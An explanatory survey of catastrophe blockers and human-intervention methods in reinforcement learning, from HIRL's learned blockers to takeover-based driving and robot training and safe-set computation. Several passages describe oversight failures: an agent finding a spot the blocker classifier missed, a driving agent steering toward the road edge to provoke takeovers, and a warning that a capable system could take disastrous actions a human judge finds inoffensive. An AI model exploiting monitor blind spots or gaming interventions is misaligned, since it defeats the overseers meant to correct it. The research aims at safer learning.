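# Catastrophe Blockers and Shields in Reinforcement Learning

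## What a catastrophe blocker does and why trial and error needs one

A catastrophe blocker sits between a learning agent and its environment, checks each action the agent proposes, and stops the few that would be disastrous. The checker may be a person watching a screen, a classifier trained to copy that person's decisions, or a rule that engineers compute from a model of the environment. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by acting and observing what follows. Because the program learns which actions are bad by taking them, it will take disastrous ones too unless something stops it.

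### Reinforcement learning in brief

The learning program, or *agent*, works in steps. At each step it observes the *state* of its environment (for a car, its position, speed and surroundings), chooses an *action* such as braking, and receives a *reward*, a number that the designers set up to be high when things go well. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. Many tasks are divided into *episodes*, which are separate attempts such as one game or one journey, and the environment returns to a starting state after each one.

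Researchers usually model the environment as a Markov decision process, which *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) writes as M = (S, A, T, R, γ). S is the set of states and A the set of actions. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the reward for taking a in s. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and it usually starts out knowing neither T nor R.

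A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error, so it has to explore. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes exploration as taking actions that don't look best on present information but teach the agent something about its environment. Epsilon-greedy picks an action at random some of the time, while R-max treats untried actions as if they were good. Neither has a mechanism for avoiding danger. Methods that follow a coherent exploration plan over many steps could do more harm than random choice, because a sustained bad plan can go further wrong than an isolated bad move. Bad exploration loses some points in an Atari game, but it may fly a robot helicopter into the ground.

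### One step with a blocker in the loop

Suppose an agent early in its training is driving a car, and a pedestrian has stepped onto a crossing ahead. The agent proposes the action a = accelerate. In the scheme of Saunders and colleagues, an overseer checks the pair (s, a) before the car acts, judges it catastrophic, and sends a safe action, a* = brake, to the environment instead. The car slows and the environment moves to its next state. The overseer also replaces the reward that braking would normally earn with a negative number r*, the *intervention penalty*. If the agent had proposed to slow down, or to change lanes with plenty of room, the overseer would have passed the action on unchanged and the agent would have received the ordinary reward R(s, a).

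To the agent, this is equivalent to a slightly different environment. For every blocked pair, the action a now leads wherever a* would have led, and its reward is r*. The scheme does not depend on how the agent learns, so the same blocker can protect agents with quite different algorithms.

The block protects the pedestrian now, while the penalty affects what the agent proposes next time. The block would keep the pedestrian safe even if there were no penalty, but without the block, the agent would have to hit someone before it could learn anything from the penalty.

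Saunders and colleagues define a *catastrophic action* as one that the overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. They contrast this with a merely poor action. A car that drives slowly while it learns is tolerable, but one that hits pedestrians is not. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) instead defines a catastrophe as an error that no later good performance can make up for. A crash meets both definitions, but some actions meet only the first. In the Atari experiments of Saunders and colleagues, one "catastrophe" was moving the paddle too near the bottom of the screen in Pong, which does no lasting harm. The overseer's standard is the one that matters for a blocker, since the overseer decides which actions to block.

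### Why experience alone is not enough

If nothing blocks its actions, even an enormous negative reward for hitting someone doesn't teach an agent to avoid the first collision, because it learns about the penalty only by hitting someone. Saunders and colleagues make this point about *model-free* agents, which estimate the value of actions directly from experience and don't model the environment. Without prior knowledge, such an agent learns to avoid a catastrophic action only after trying it or a similar one. Even then it may forget, as their own agents did.

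Plaut and colleagues reduce the difficulty to a problem with two actions, which they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever, the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. Suppose there are two copies of this world with the labels swapped. The agent has seen nothing before its first move, so it picks action 1 with the same probability p in both copies. It ends up in Hell with probability p in one copy and 1 − p in the other, and at least one of those numbers is a half or more. A cleverer algorithm would not help, because the agent lacks the information it needs to choose.

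Learning theory has many proofs that agents do well in unknown environments, but nearly all avoid the problem of irreversible mistakes. Some assume the agent returns to its starting state at intervals. Others assume it can always get from any state to any other. A less obvious way to avoid the problem is to compare the agent only with what it could still achieve after its earlier errors. By that measure, an agent already in Hell scores perfectly, because no action there is better than any other.

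The usual goal of shrinking the average loss per step to zero has a similar flaw. An agent that crashed a thousand times in its first million steps and ten thousand times in its first hundred million would meet that goal. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) set the stricter goal that the agent's chance of getting through the whole run without a catastrophe should approach that of a supervisor, whom they call the mentor.

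This argument applies only to agents without prior knowledge, so not every learner must crash. Amodei and colleagues give the example of someone who learns about tigers by buying a book instead of a tiger. An agent could likewise draw on a simulator, human demonstrations, or a model of the world that it builds while exploring safe regions. Saunders and colleagues point out that nobody can simulate humans accurately for many tasks, and that safety matters most in tasks that involve humans. They also note that a policy trained to imitate a demonstrator can go wrong wherever it deviates from the demonstration, and that further reinforcement learning can bring back catastrophic behaviour. They are more hopeful about models of the world, though they had not tested the idea.

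The agent can also ask a mentor for help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that, in general, any algorithm that asks its mentor less and less often is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could have avoided it with certainty. The agent can safely ask less often over time only under further assumptions, chiefly that the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting where no mistake is fatal. The 2025 paper extends this positive result to agents that must also earn reward, in environments with infinitely many states and no resets. A mentor helps only when the agent asks, whereas a blocker inspects every action.

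### Safe exploration and Christiano's split

Researchers had already written a good deal about safe exploration by 2016, when Amodei and colleagues called it arguably the most studied problem on their list of ways that AI systems cause accidents. Their running example is a cleaning robot. In the version in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), the robot must try out faster ways to mop without pushing the mop into an electrical outlet. The standard remedy was a hard-coded override. For example, a robot helicopter that came too close to the ground would drop its learned policy and run a fixed sequence to gain altitude. Amodei and colleagues thought this worked well when only a few things could go wrong and the designers knew all of them beforehand, but they doubted that anyone could list them all for an agent running a power grid. They also considered having a human check risky actions,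 but worried that there would be too many actions or that they would come too fast.

A few weeks earlier Paul Christiano, one of the paper's co-authors, had posted *Learning with catastrophes* (2016). He defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that we would not let it happen even once, and scored a learner on the probability that it ever causes a catastrophe and on the reward it collects if it does not. The goal is to do as well as the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision. A commenter objected that such a policy might not exist. If the environment can do anything and the judge looks only at outcomes, some environments produce a disaster whatever the agent does. The judge therefore has to assess the agent's decisions. Christiano's criteria support this, since a failure counts only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision on observations that we could fairly expect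 it to handle.

Christiano's remedy was to search for situations in which the agent would fail, train it on them, and repeat until the search found no more. In his model, the judge can label any sequence of observations and actions during training, including invented ones, but the agent has no time to consult it while acting for real. Christiano acknowledged that the search is exponentially large, and practical versions use a second program to look for failures. A blocker instead uses the judge when the agent acts, so failures need not be found in advance, but the judge must answer in time.

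Both approaches treat catastrophes separately from everything else, and Christiano explained the reasons more fully in a later post, *Low stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, so it is enough for a system to do well on average. When circumstances change, the system may do badly for a while, but the damage stays small while its developers collect new data and retrain it. Compared with a system that does what its designers want, he aims for a total loss of order ρk√T, where T is the number of decisions, ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause, and k is the delay before retraining catches up. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the loss per decision shrinks towards zero as decisions accumulate. This bound has been proved for convex problems. Training neural networks is not a convex problem, and Christiano expects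 a similar result there but cannot prove it.

The bound is useless once ρ is as large as everything at stake, as it is in a catastrophe. He therefore roughly divides the problem of aligning AI systems with human intentions into "low stakes and handling catastrophes". *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) adopts the same division.

The split is useful only if the catastrophic part is small. Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* quotes the two conditions that Christiano attached to the idea of acceptable behaviour. A model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high average reward should be good enough for us, and requiring acceptability should not make a hard task much harder. The standard is deliberately low, so honest mistakes and failing to do anything interesting both count as acceptable. Ordinary training,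 which is good at improving averages, can then handle performance, and the worst-case guarantee has to cover only a modest requirement.

Hubinger argues that putting acceptability into the reward gives only an average-case assurance, and only while the system meets the same kinds of situation it met in training. In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, the Alignment Research Center likewise warns that training for average performance can fail to control the probability of rare and very harmful events.

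The second condition is the doubtful one, because a veto that blocks a lot of useful behaviour would make the task much harder. Christiano also concedes that a low-stakes world can still go badly wrong through many small, harmful changes that humans cannot understand. A blocker that looks for single disastrous actions would not stop these changes.

### Misses, false alarms and coverage gaps

A blocker either allows or stops each action, so it can make two kinds of error. A *miss* is a catastrophic action that it lets through, and a *false alarm* is an acceptable action that it stops. The miss rate is a share of the catastrophic actions the agent proposes, and the false-alarm rate is a share of the acceptable ones.

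Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are catastrophic. A blocker that stops 19 of the 20 and also stops 500 harmless actions has a miss rate of 5 per cent and a false-alarm rate of about 5 per cent, and it makes 501 errors. A blocker that never stops anything makes only 20 errors, so it is 99.8 per cent accurate but useless. Designers therefore accept more false alarms to reduce misses.

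A *coverage gap* is a route to catastrophe that the blocker does not check at all. The helicopter's override may respond perfectly whenever the ground is too close and still do nothing about a power line at fifty metres. More training examples or a stricter threshold reduce misses but do not close the gap, and the override would still pass a test on low-altitude flights.

### What a perfect blocker would guarantee

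If a blocker has no misses and no gaps, every action that reaches the environment is either one the overseer accepts or a safe substitute, so no catastrophic action takes effect at any step, including the first step of training. This holds whatever the agent does, even if it acts at random, has forgotten what it learned, or is looking for ways to cause harm. It doesn't guarantee any reward. In a driving task, a blocker that replaced every action with braking would prevent catastrophes, but the car would never move. It also doesn't show how the agent would behave without the blocker.

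The guarantee rests on these conditions:

- Every action that could cause a catastrophe passes through the check.
- The blocker recognises catastrophic actions in every state the agent reaches. Those states change as the agent learns, so a classifier will meet situations unlike its training examples.
- When the check happens, a safe action still exists and the blocker chooses it. Saunders and colleagues call such catastrophes "locally avoidable" and used no other kind. In Pong, by contrast, the mistake that loses a point may lie hundreds of frames back. One of their methods made the agent choose again after a block but always left one action open, so if every available action were catastrophic, one would get through.
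- The environment is slow enough, or can wait, for the verdict. This rules out human overseers for tasks that are fast by nature.
- The blocker keeps running for as long as the agent acts.
- The overseer can tell which actions are catastrophic. Christiano warned that a powerful system might take actions that are disastrous but look inoffensive to a human judge, and he wanted the judge to be a team of humans and AI more competent than the system under training.

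## Training a blocker from human interventions

A human overseer can block well for a few hours, but a deep reinforcement learning agent may need millions of steps to learn a single video game. Saunders and colleagues therefore had a person do the blocking only at the start, then trained a classifier on that person's decisions to take over. They called the scheme Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning (HIRL).

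### From the human to the classifier

HIRL has three phases. In the first, which took about 4.5 hours, a person watches every frame as a new agent plays a slowed-down Atari game, and blocks each catastrophic action before it takes effect. Saunders and Sastry did this themselves. At every step the software stores the state, the agent's proposed action, and whether the human blocked it.

The game then pauses while the researchers train a convolutional neural network, a kind of network suited to images, to predict the label from the screen and the proposed action. Its input image is in colour and more detailed than the small greyscale frames the agent learns from. For Pong the network was tiny, with two convolutional layers of four filters each, followed by two layers of ten units. Space Invaders and Road Runner needed a larger network, and for those games the researchers also cleaned the labels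 by hand and gave the rare catastrophic examples as much total weight as the safe ones.

For each proposed action, the network outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the blocker stops the action if that number exceeds a threshold. The threshold can start very low, so that the blocker stops many harmless actions, and the researchers then raise it until the agent has enough freedom to learn the game. This simple procedure was good enough for their experiments.

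In the third phase, the blocker replaces the human and stays on permanently, and the game runs at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours. The agent keeps learning and still receives a penalty for each blocked action.

A blocker must also replace the action it stops. Ideally it would learn the replacement from the human too, but Saunders and colleagues used simpler methods, which they thought unlikely to change their conclusions. In Pong the blocker always substituted "Up", and in Space Invaders it kept the agent's move but removed "Fire". These are *fixed replacements*, which work when somebody can name a safe alternative in advance. For Road Runner they used *action pruning*, in which the blocked action never reaches the environment and the agent receives a penalty and chooses again until the blocker accepts its choice. The blocker always allows the action with the lowest danger score.

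### Three games and three invented catastrophes

Atari games contain no real disasters, so Saunders and colleagues defined a catastrophe for each game. In Pong, it was the paddle going near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was the agent shooting its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, it was losing a life on the first level, which mostly happens when the Coyote catches the Road Runner. Without oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game.

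Under HIRL the agents in Pong and Space Invaders caused no catastrophes and still learned to play well. In Road Runner the death rate fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, which still meant one death in every 10,000 frames. An earlier Road Runner blocker had done much worse because the agent found a spot on the screen where the classifier failed to recognise the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the training set of 20,000 frames and retrained the classifier. That alone cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

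The main comparison was with an agent that began under the same human oversight but afterwards received a large negative reward for catastrophic actions instead of being blocked from taking them. In Pong and Road Runner this penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode, so causing a catastrophe could never be worthwhile. The penalised agent caused far fewer catastrophes than an agent with no oversight, but its catastrophe rate did not appear to be falling towards zero in any of the games. In Pong this was because the agent kept forgetting what it had learned from the penalty.

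The blocked agents also scored better and improved faster, even though frequent blocking changes how the game responds to the agent's moves and could have made learning harder. The comparison is weakest in Space Invaders, where the learning algorithm clipped every reward to +1 or −1, so no penalty could outweigh the points available in an episode.

### One blocker for several agents

The Pong classifier learned from a person overseeing one agent, trained with the A3C algorithm. If it worked only for that agent, every new design would need another 4.5 hours of human oversight. Saunders and colleagues tested it on A3C agents with different architectures and settings, on an agent that used a quite different algorithm, Double DQN, and on an A3C agent first trained on a modified Pong in which entering the forbidden zone earned points. The blocker stopped every catastrophe in all these cases, and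 the agents still mastered the game.

The last agent is the most interesting because it already tended to head for the forbidden zone. But Pong is a very easy test. The forbidden region is a strip of the screen, and the classifier has little to learn beyond where the paddle is and which way it is about to move. Road Runner had more varied catastrophes, and an early blocker failed there against the agent it was supposed to oversee. The Pong result shows that a blocker can work on agents other than the one it was trained on when the catastrophe is that simple, but it is weak evidence about more complicated catastrophes.

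### What the labels cost

The human's time, C, is the time needed to judge one observation multiplied by the number of observations. Most observations are safe, whereas the classifier needs a certain number of catastrophic ones, so Saunders and colleagues wrote the cost as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the average time per observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the classifier needs, and ρ is the number of observations the human must watch for each catastrophic one that turns up. In Pong t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120. That gives 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

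The ratio ρ was small only because a fresh agent often tries catastrophic actions. After about 200,000 frames, the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, and ρ had risen to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that behaved this well, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds, or about 110 days of continuous watching. Even at a tenth of a second per frame, which is near the limit of human speed, it would have taken two weeks.

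So the better an agent behaves, the longer it takes to train a blocker for it. Even a well-behaved agent might need one, as in the 110-day case. An agent trained in a similar environment may have learned to avoid the catastrophe there, but nobody can be sure that it will do so in the new one.

The intervention penalty can also reduce the variety of examples the overseer gets to label. In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left of the screen. After the overseer blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it received no penalties, and for many episodes it never went under the other two. Waiting for it to reach them would have taken an estimated 70 hours, so the researchers started some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right.

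Some catastrophes are also hard to reach. If every fatal fall from a ledge counted as a catastrophe in Montezuma's Revenge, a game of many rooms, agents of the time might have needed 100 million frames to visit all the rooms with ledges. Saunders and colleagues estimated that the overseer would have to work for a year or more. They concluded that HIRL as they had built it would not scale to other Atari games, let alone to richer environments.

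Even so, the scheme saved a great deal of labour where it worked. In a 2018 extended abstract, the same researchers reported that labelling about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders took 4 hours, and that supervising all 5 million frames of training would have taken 125 hours. At the same labelling rate, 5 million frames would take 500 hours. The researchers do not explain the difference, but 125 hours would be right if the human had to judge only one frame in four, which is how often the agent chose an action.

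### Ways to make the labels cheaper

Some of the remedies Saunders and colleagues proposed follow from the formula. A classifier that learns from fewer examples lowers N. Letting the agent look for catastrophes lowers ρ, for instance by using an agent that explores aggressively at first or one that has practised causing catastrophes in a simulator. A more efficient learner helps in a game like Montezuma's Revenge because it reaches the dangerous rooms sooner, but it can also backfire by learning sooner to avoid the actions the classifier needs as training examples.

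The human could also watch only some of the time. In many environments the agent spends long periods far from danger, or in regions where the blocker has already proved reliable, and the overseer could take a break until the agent approaches somewhere new. An algorithm would then have to decide when to call the human back, without missing any new kind of catastrophe. If the environment allows delays, the algorithm could hold back any unfamiliar action until a person has judged it. Saunders returned to this problem in *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020). He said that if an agent tries some kinds of action only late in training, either the human has to watch throughout or something has to detect the new situations and bring the human back.

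Overseers could also explain what makes an action catastrophic. This takes longer per label but might let the classifier learn from fewer labels. The last proposal was an agent with a model of its environment. Such an agent might foresee disasters much as chemists avoid some substances that no human has ever been exposed to.

*Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) combined a blocker with a learned model. The agent first explored at random for 50 episodes and trained a network to predict the next state and reward. For the next 150 episodes, it chose each action by generating many random action sequences, running them through the network and taking the first action of the best one. The successful runs then gave a head start to a model-free learner, which trained for 1,000 more episodes. A human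 blocked unsafe actions only during the first 25 episodes, up to 1,000 steps, and a classifier took over after that.

They tested this in two small grid worlds, one with fire to avoid and one with water. Over all of training, their combined agent entered the fire 7 times and the water 22 times, while an ordinary learner with a blocker entered the fire 54 times and the water 157 times. The model accounts for part of the gain, since the combined agent had fewer accidents than the ordinary learner even when neither had a blocker.

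The classifier also seemed to learn more from the varied data collected during early exploration. After 1,000 steps of human labels from the model-based agent, it caught every catastrophic action in a held-out test, compared with 96 per cent for one trained on the ordinary learner. Both scores overstated how well the blockers worked during training. In the water world, a blocker that caught 96 per cent in the test only reduced the ordinary learner's catastrophes from 188 to 157, and the one with the perfect score still allowed 22. The agents may have later reached states that the test set did not represent, but Prakash and colleagues did not investigate this. They also did not test whether a model can predict a kind of catastrophe absent from its training data, which was the most attractive part of the original proposal.

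### From vetoes to takeovers

In HIRL the human gives one bit of information at each step. Saunders argued in the 2020 interview that this is a strength, since it is often easier to check that an action is safe than to say which action is best. A person who takes over the controls gives much more information by demonstrating what to do, but has to be able to do the task. Most later work on human intervention in driving and robotics has relied on such takeovers.

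An early example is *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), which deals with self-driving. It modifies DAgger, which trains a policy to imitate an expert and, while collecting data, decides by a weighted coin toss at each step whether the expert or the learner is in control. Kelly and colleagues thought this worked poorly for human drivers, who will feel a lag in the car if their steering only sometimes has an effect, and may overcorrect. In *HG-DAgger*, the learner drives until the human sees it enter an unsafe situation. The human then has full control until the car is safe again, and the system records the human's actions only during these recoveries.

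They trained policies in simulation and on a real car, which had to weave between simulated stationary cars. In simulation, the resulting policy had fewer road departures and collisions per metre than policies trained with DAgger or by plain imitation. They warned that the method does not suit tasks in which a person cannot spot danger and react quickly.

The overseer in this scheme takes over whenever the car is getting into trouble, not only when an action would be catastrophic. The same is true of later schemes based on it, so a low number of takeovers is some evidence of general competence as well as safety.

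Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, used reinforcement learning to train a driving agent from human takeovers in a simulator, without a reward. Whenever the human takes over, their method, HACO, raises the estimated value of the human's action and lowers that of the agent's. It also penalizes the agent for causing the takeover. Without this penalty, the agent drove straight toward the edge of the road, where the human would take over.

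The human overseer prevented most accidents early in training. HACO agents still caused about 30 safety violations in all, mostly collisions, with a person supervising throughout. An ordinary reinforcement learner that did about as well in the final test, reaching its destination roughly 82 per cent of the time, caused about 2,770. The HACO agents also picked up the human's caution. People tend to rescue a car by slowing it down, and the trained agents drove slowly and gave way too often at junctions.

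*Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025) simplifies this. The method gives the human's action a value of +1 and the agent's overruled action a value of −1, then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to spread those values to the steps that led up to the takeover. The trained agents succeeded in 86 per cent of test drives in MetaDrive, the simulator that Li and colleagues had used.

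They also reran HACO and got a success rate of 14 per cent, compared with the 83 per cent Li and colleagues had reported. One likely cause is that the overseers in the rerun used a keyboard, while those in the original experiments used a steering wheel and pedals. Experiments with human overseers are expensive and researchers often run them only once, so a difference in the person or the controls can easily look like a difference between methods.

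### Robots outside the simulator

In 2024 and 2025, researchers applied the approach to physical machines. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained robot arms to insert memory cards, assemble a shelf, flip objects in a pan and fit a timing belt over pulleys. A person watched the arm and took over with a hand controller when the arm got stuck or headed for a state it could not recover from. The trained policies succeeded in 100 out of 100 trials on nearly every task, and the share of time under human control fell to zero in the tasks the researchers plotted.

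Live corrections mattered more than demonstrations. Without corrections, the success rate was 48 per cent on the memory card task and zero on the car dashboard task, even with 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 to 30. The main protection against damage was a low-level controller rather than the human. It limited the arm's movements so that even random actions were safe enough to try. For a task in which the robot used a whip to knock a block out of a Jenga tower, the researchers considered live corrections impractical and relied on 30 demonstrations.

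In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot from scratch, without any reward. One task was to move forward and stop if a person suddenly stepped in the way, and the other was to follow a person at a distance. Their method adds direct imitation of the human's actions to the value-labelling approach.

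| Work | What the human supplied | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly and colleagues | Demonstrations, then driving during takeovers | 10,000 recorded actions, then about 2,000 in each of five rounds |
| Li and colleagues | Steering and pedals during takeovers | About 50 minutes of supervision, with the human driving for 8,316 of 30,000 steps |
| *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* | Driving during takeovers | About 1 hour in MetaDrive, 30 minutes in CARLA and 16 minutes in the video game GTA V |
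| Luo and colleagues | 20 to 30 demonstrations per task, examples of success and failure, live corrections | 1 to 2.5 hours for nearly all tasks, 6 hours for the timing belt |
| Peng and colleagues | Takeovers, with no reward or earlier training | Up to 15 minutes per robot |

Apart from the 6 hours for the timing belt, the times that the researchers give in hours or minutes are shorter than HIRL's 4.5 hours, even though the tasks are arguably harder than Pong. This is partly because a takeover gives more information than a veto. But the hours in HIRL produced a blocker that can oversee other agents indefinitely, while the time in the table produced one trained policy, which the researchers then tested without oversight.

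### Late corrections and tired overseers

Takeovers are an imperfect training signal, partly because people react late. By the time the driver grabs the wheel, the agent may already be doing the right thing, and it is penalized for an earlier mistake. Li and colleagues reduced this problem by making the penalty for a takeover depend on how far the agent's action differed from the human's. When they used a fixed penalty instead, the agent learned not to move at all.

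*Improving While Deployed* (2026) handles the delay differently, for a driving model that learns from takeovers already in its driving logs. It trains the model on each human correction and on copies that begin half a second earlier, a second earlier, and so on. *ROVE* (2026), which works with humanoid robots, treats human takeovers as a mixture of good and bad examples because these robots are hard to control remotely. *MILE* (2025) models how people decide to intervene in order to learn more from each takeover. With a handful of interventions, it reached near-optimal success on several simulated tasks.

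Liu (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, argues that the need for constant human vigilance limits how long and how widely robots can train, because overseers are costly, react slowly and get tired. Several groups in 2026 therefore trained a model to do the intervening, reviving HIRL's handover from human to machine. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, trained a model that detects when a robot's exploration is getting nowhere and steers it back to a more promising state. It cut human interventions by 57 per cent compared with the best earlier methods, and raised the average success rate by 8.6 per cent.

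Those interventions prevent wasted time more than danger. In the follow-up, *UniIntervene++* (2026), the learned model decides when to step in, what to do and when to give control back, but a human can still take over as a safety backstop. In HIRL, by contrast, the human stopped supervising permanently after 4.5 hours.

*How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest descendant of the HIRL classifier. A robot hand was trained on five tasks, starting from 15 to 30 demonstrations of each. An operator pressed a pedal to take over only when the hand was about to drop the object or leave its workspace. From the pedal presses, a network learns to predict the chance that the human will take over at the next step. Like a blocker, the network imitates an overseer's decisions, but it cannot block actions. Instead, the agent trains to avoid actions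 that the network rates as likely to lead to a takeover.

On the drawer-opening task, the operator controlled 1.8 per cent of steps at the end of training, compared with 11.3 per cent for a similar method without the prediction network. Each result comes from one operator and one training run. In the final tests, the operator could only hit an emergency stop, and the hand succeeded in 85 to 100 per cent of attempts, depending on the task. The failures included drops and workspace violations, which the pedal was meant to prevent during training.

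## Blocking the way into unrecoverable states

Most of the human overseers and classifiers described so far intervene just before the damage. That is enough when a single good action can still prevent it, as in the Atari games of Saunders and colleagues, who used only "locally avoidable" catastrophes. In many physical tasks, the damage can no longer be prevented by then.

### A cart and a ledge

Suppose a cart is x metres from a ledge and rolling towards it at v m/s, and its brakes can decelerate it by at most a m/s². Under full braking, the cart travels v²/(2a) metres before it stops. Once v²/(2a) is greater than x, the cart will go over the ledge whatever the controller does.

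Let a be 2 m/s², and let the blocker take over only in the last metre, where it always brakes as hard as it can. A cart moving at 2 m/s needs 4/4 = 1 metre to stop, so it stops at the edge. A cart moving at 4 m/s needs 16/4 = 4 metres, so it goes over the edge at about 3.5 m/s with its brakes fully on. Braking is the best action left in the last metre, but the faster cart needed to start braking at least three metres earlier.

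A state like this is *unrecoverable*. No catastrophe has happened yet, but no available action can reliably prevent one. A blocker therefore has to stop the actions that lead into such states, and those actions can look harmless. Suppose the blocker checks the cart twice a second, and the cart is 5 metres from the ledge at 4 m/s. It needs 4 metres to stop, so it is still recoverable. If it coasts for half a second, it will be 3 metres away at the same speed and unable to stop in time. The blocker has to veto coasting and brake immediately, although the cart would take more than a second to reach the ledge.

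The same ledge is thus locally avoidable for a slow cart but not for a fast one. Saunders and colleagues noted that driving contains both kinds of catastrophe and expected their scheme to work better on the locally avoidable kind. To prevent that kind, the human only has to see that a catastrophe is imminent and choose an action that averts it, which takes no skill at the game. The other kind demands a much better understanding of the environment. It is also harder for a classifier, because if people veto only in the last metre before the ledge, the classifier will learn to recognise danger only there.

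### Computing the safe set

If engineers know how the environment works, they can calculate in advance from which states the agent can stay safe forever. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses *controlled-invariant* sets. From every state in such a set, the agent has an action whose possible outcomes all lie in the set too, so it can stay inside indefinitely. The *safe set* is the largest controlled-invariant set that contains no catastrophic state. An action is safe if all its possible outcomes lie in the safe set.

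Keeping an agent out of unrecoverable states takes a stricter test than checking whether anything is wrong now. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) call a state *admissible* if it breaks no safety rule, and note that near the edge of the admissible region there may be no action that keeps the next state inside. They therefore keep the system within a smaller set. But their written definition requires only that each state in this set have one action leading to an admissible state, which is too weak. A cart moving at 4 m/s, 2.5 metres from the ledge, can brake for half a second and still be on solid ground, but it will go over soon afterwards.

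In a small problem with a known model, a short procedure finds the safe set:

1. List every state that is not itself catastrophic.
2. Delete each state that has no action sure to lead to a state still on the list.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass deletes nothing.

The passes must be repeated because deleting one state may remove the only way out of another. The procedure always ends, since every pass except the last deletes at least one state.

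A grid version of the cart illustrates the procedure. The cart has between 0 and 4 free cells ahead of it, and a speed between 0 and 3 cells per step. At each step the controller lowers the speed by one, keeps it, or raises it by one, up to 3. The cart then moves forward by its new speed, and falls if that is more than the number of free cells. There are 20 states, and the table gives the pass in which the procedure deletes each unsafe one.

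| Speed | 0 free cells | 1 free cell | 2 free cells | 3 free cells | 4 free cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 2 | pass 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 3 | pass 1 | pass 1 | pass 2 | safe | safe |

The first pass deletes the three states in which the cart falls immediately even if it brakes. The state with speed 3 and 2 free cells survives this pass, because braking leaves the cart on the last cell at speed 2. The second pass deletes it, because the first pass deleted the state that braking leads to. The third pass deletes nothing, and 16 states remain.

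Suppose the cart has 4 free cells at speed 2 and the agent proposes to accelerate. The cart would end up at speed 3 with 1 free cell. That state is on solid ground but outside the safe set, so the blocker vetoes the action. Keeping speed 2 would leave the cart with 2 free cells, which the blocker allows.

Being "sure" in step 2 is a very strict requirement. Suppose the brakes occasionally fail, so that braking sometimes leaves the speed unchanged. Even a cart at speed 1 could then fall if the brakes failed enough times in a row. The procedure would therefore delete every state in which the cart is moving, however rare the failures were, and the blocker would never let a stationary cart start.

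The calculation also requires a complete list of each action's possible outcomes, and the number of states multiplies with every variable that engineers add. Shields apply the same idea by treating the environment as an opponent in a "safety game" with rules written in temporal logic. Safety filters for continuous systems often mark the edge of the safe set with a barrier function. All of these methods start from a model of the environment, which a learning agent usually lacks.

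### Backup policies and the way home

Several methods estimate which states are recoverable while the agent is still learning. In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) wanted to let an agent explore the controls of an industrial plant without damaging the plant. They call a transition *fatal* if its reward is below a fixed threshold. A state is *supercritical*, or unrecoverable, if no policy can guarantee avoiding fatal transitions from then on. A *critical* state is recoverable, but at least one of its actions is fatal or can lead to a supercritical state. In the grid, speed 2 with 4 free cells is critical because accelerating from there loses the cart.

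They tested their method on a simplified simulation of a gas turbine. More fuel gives more power, but it can also make the combustion chamber hum, and heavy humming damages the turbine. When the fuel level is above half its maximum, the humming grows at every step, and the agent can cut the fuel by only 0.05 per step. According to their equations, a fuel level of 0.8 with humming of 2.5 earns a reward of 2.34, about twice what the best policy averages, so an agent that watched only its rewards would have no warning of danger. But even if the agent then cuts the fuel at every step, the humming climbs to 8.19 on the fourth step and the reward falls to −1.16, past the fatal threshold of −1.

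Hans and colleagues used two components to prevent this. A *backup policy* leads the system back to familiar, safe states. A *safety function* estimates the lowest reward the agent would meet if it took a given action and followed the backup policy from then on. The agent tries only actions that the safety function rates as safe, and it works outwards gradually from its starting state. The plant's existing controller can serve as the backup policy if it is safe. Otherwise the agent has to learn one, using a rule that looks for the best worst case instead of the highest total:

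Q(s, a) = min over s′ of min[R(s, a, s′), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

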